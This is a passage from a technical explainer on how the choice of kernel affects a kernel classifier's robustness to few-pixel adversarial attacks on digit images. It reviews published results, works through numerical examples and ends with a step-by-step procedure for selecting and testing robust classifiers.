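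| Kernel | Accuracy | Gap between the thresholds | Limit for one pixel | Pixels an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 74% | 2.44 | 1.88 | at least 2 |
| Exponential | 76.5% | 3.18 | 5.74 | at least 1 |

The exponential kernel was slightly more accurate, but its one-pixel limit was larger than the gap, so the proof doesn't rule out a successful one-pixel attack. Some of the difference arises because the proof approximates the exponential kernel with a sum of seven RBF kernels. Smith and colleagues suspect most of it comes from the steepness of the score.

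The exponential kernel has a sharp peak at every stored point. If an input matches a stored point exactly and the lengthscale is 4, fully switching one pixel reduces their similarity by 22% with the exponential kernel and by only 3% with the RBF kernel.

Further from a stored point, the exponential kernel is less sensitive than the RBF kernel. If the switch raises the squared distance from 40 to 41, the similarity falls by 2% with the exponential kernel and still by 3% with the RBF kernel. The adversarial bound has to cover inputs right next to a stored point, but few real digits are that close. The exponential kernel might therefore do better against attacks on real digits than it does in the proof, though its weights would also be different.

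Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn kernels as a default because the RBF kernel can make the variance too small. The exponential kernel is the roughest of the commonly used Matérn kernels, so a designer who follows their advice should probably start with a smoother one.

### Matching the kernel to the attack

Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, argue that choosing the right kernel is crucial to an SVM's security, and they report that results on spam and malicious PDF files support their analysis. Russu explains the reasoning in a doctoral thesis, which recommends the RBF kernel against attacks that change many inputs slightly. Against attacks that change a few inputs a lot, it recommends the Laplacian kernel:

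k(x, x′) = exp(−γ Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|)

This kernel sums the absolute differences between the inputs, whereas the exponential kernel above uses the straight-line distance.

The recommendation extends a result for linear classifiers. An attacker can change a linear classifier's score by at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. Training should therefore keep the largest weight small, which spreads the weights evenly. Russu tested this on images of eights and nines and found that a linear SVM trained this way was much more secure than an ordinary one against sparse attacks, but less secure against attacks that changed many pixels slightly.

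The thesis's argument for kernels is weaker. The thesis claims that the score can fall by at most Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ)(1 − e^(−γd)), where d is the size of the change, but this fails for training images with negative weights. Suppose the only training image has a weight of −1 and is at a distance of 5 from the input, with γ = 0.1. Moving the input closer by 1 raises the similarity from 0.61 to 0.67, so the score falls by 0.06. According to the formula, the score should have risen by at least 0.06.

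Switching between the Laplacian and RBF kernels should make little difference on MNIST, because its digits are mostly black and white. If every pixel is either black (0) or white (1), the sum of absolute differences and the sum of squared differences both equal the number of pixels that differ, so the two kernels give identical similarities for the same γ. With intermediate grey levels, the Laplacian kernel reacts more to small changes. For example, altering 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives a total absolute difference of 10 but a total squared difference of 1.

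The choice of kernel matters more for inputs that are counts, such as the number of times a keyword appears in a PDF file. Adding ten copies of one keyword gives an absolute difference of 10 but a squared difference of 100. With γ = 0.01, the altered file's similarity to the original is 0.90 with the Laplacian kernel and 0.37 with the RBF kernel.

The other suggestions in Russu's thesis apply to any RBF SVM. One is to reduce γ, which makes the lengthscale longer. Another is to penalize training errors on malicious examples less than errors on harmless ones, because the penalty limits the weights. Russu warns that the effect depends on the data, and unequal penalties helped only slightly in the experiments with linear SVMs.

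If only one kind of error matters, the SVM's constant b can make the attack harder, because the score approaches b far from the training data. In malware detection, for example, if b is on the malicious side, an attacker can't get a malicious file accepted just by making it unlike anything in the training set. For digits, both kinds of error usually matter, and this would protect one class while making the other easier to attack.

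### Kernels that use the layout of the image

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between pixels, so a change to one pixel alone counts as unusually large. Using it in place of the RBF kernel's ordinary distance can therefore make a classifier more sensitive to such changes.

The earlier example with two correlated pixels shows the effect. The table uses a correlation of 0.9, a long lengthscale and a damping λ of 0.1. The smoothed distance in the last row gives squared differences between the two pixels a ninth of their usual weight, as if the image were blurred.

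| Distance in the kernel | Effect of brightening the first pixel by 1 | Effect of brightening both by 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1.57 gaps | 0.43 gaps | 75.1% |
| Ordinary | 1.37 gaps | 0.63 gaps | 74.1% |
| Smoothed | 0.91 gaps | 1.09 gaps | 67.9% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, noise no longer reduces the classifier's reliance on the difference between the pixels. Smoothing cuts the effect of a single pixel by a third. Brightening both pixels then moves the score further than brightening one, so the best attack looks more like a pen stroke. But smoothing lowers accuracy by six percentage points. Using the ordinary distance with more noise gave almost the same result (0.97 gaps and 68.7%), so in this example smoothing is no better than assuming noisier data. The trade-off could be different in a full image, where each pixel has many neighbours.

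A convolutional kernel compares small patches of two images instead of whole images. In the simplest version, the classifier scores each patch and adds up the scores. A 28 × 28 image has 576 overlapping patches of 5 × 5 pixels, and each pixel belongs to at most 25 of them. If every patch has equal weight and the same range of possible scores, one pixel can move the total by at most 4.3% of its range. That may still be enough to change the predicted class, because the scores of real digits could occupy a small part of the range. Changing five well-separated pixels could also affect 125 patches.

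Smith and colleagues mention that their bound might be extended to convolutional Gaussian processes, but this would first require a way to approximate a convolutional kernel with RBF kernels.

### Kernel classifier or neural network?

The main argument for an RBF classifier is that it loses confidence far from its training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested this on MNIST with a one-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow RBF network, which also scores inputs by their distance to stored points, misclassified 55.4%, but with low confidence in the wrong labels.

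The attack limited the largest change to any pixel (L∞), so these error rates are weak evidence of how many pixels an attacker needs. The loss of confidence is still relevant to few-pixel attacks, because it is the same pull towards zero that makes a confident misclassification harder.

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, make a broader case. They fitted statistical models to photographs of faces and to digits, then generated new images from the models. This let them compute the most accurate possible classifier and compare trained classifiers with it. They measured the average L2 size of successful attacks. For telling smiling faces from others, the results were:

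| Classifier | Average L2 size of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Most accurate possible | 3.14 |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

The RBF SVM was also more robust than the network on real photographs, but its advantage depended on the lengthscale. If the lengthscale was too long, the RBF SVM performed much like the linear SVM. Long lengthscales are therefore not always safer, despite the large guarantees for zeros and ones.

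An L2 size of 2.23 doesn't rule out an attack on a few pixels. Switching five greyscale pixels between black and white gives an L2 size of 2.24. In a colour photograph, where all three colour values of a pixel can change, two pixels are enough to reach that size. An attack that minimises the L2 size normally spreads the change over the whole image, so it doesn't test how few pixels an attack needs.

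The RBF SVM was also less accurate on harder images. Its accuracy was on average 7% lower than the network's on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Richardson and Weiss hope that better regularisation will make neural networks robust too, and say they are not advocating a return to RBF SVMs.

In the MIT thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Wang doesn't name a measure of perturbation in the abstract, so it's unclear from the abstract whether this applies to few-pixel attacks. Wang also found theoretical evidence that accuracy and robustness are more likely than not to conflict, and concluded that designers have to aim for robustness explicitly, through the type of model or training.

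More recent work has not settled the matter. The 2026 comparison by Yadav and colleagues favoured kernel machines, but it limited the size of the change (L∞ and L2) rather than the number of changed pixels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied 18 neural networks, also under an L∞ limit. It examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary network and small colour photographs, this set extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set comes close to almost any image, which would explain why small changes are enough. Even the most robust networks were far from matching human perception.

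An RBF classifier may also have this problem. It is confident only near its training images, but the confident region around each image extends at least a short distance in every dimension.

*How Wrong Am I?* counted how many inputs were changed in each attack. Fooling the Gaussian process took more changes than fooling the neural network on three of the four tasks. But the attacks on the two models were different and fairly simple, so this is too little evidence to say that kernel classifiers are generally harder to fool with a few pixels.

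Kernel classifiers have a practical advantage for small greyscale images and two classes, because a designer can prove a minimum number of pixels that an attacker must change for any possible input. For photographs, a neural network will probably be more accurate, and the adversarial bound doesn't scale to that many pixels.

### An order of work

1. Decide how many pixels a realistic attacker could change and what counts as success. If only one direction matters, such as a forged banknote passing as genuine, test that direction.
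2. Train candidates with a wide range of lengthscales, say from 1 to 50 for full-resolution digits. Try several noise variances, and try between two and 30 inducing points as well as the full training set. Discard any candidate that is not accurate enough on unaltered images outside the training set.
3. Compute l² ln(P/N) for a few hundred of those images, using the larger of the two sums as P. This takes little time and gives a first ranking. Then run the adversarial bound on the best few candidates, starting with about ten slices.
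4. Attack the same candidates with full knowledge of their weights. Use the exact score to try every pair of pixels, then use the line search and swaps for larger sets. Altered images made for another model are not a substitute.
5. Compare the proved minimum, the smallest successful attack and the median attack with the number of pixels from step 1. If the proofs are too weak to separate the candidates, the attacks can still rank them, but a stronger attack might change the order.
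6. Test the chosen classifier on new images with an attack that played no part in the choice. The winner among many candidates may simply be the one on which the first attack worked badly.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 after any change to the kernel or the training data. Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, took 1,000 MNIST test images and, for each one, found a slightly altered kernel that changed the predicted digit. The altered kernels were closer to the original than kernels with other reasonable settings were, so even a small adjustment can change how the classifier labels a particular image.
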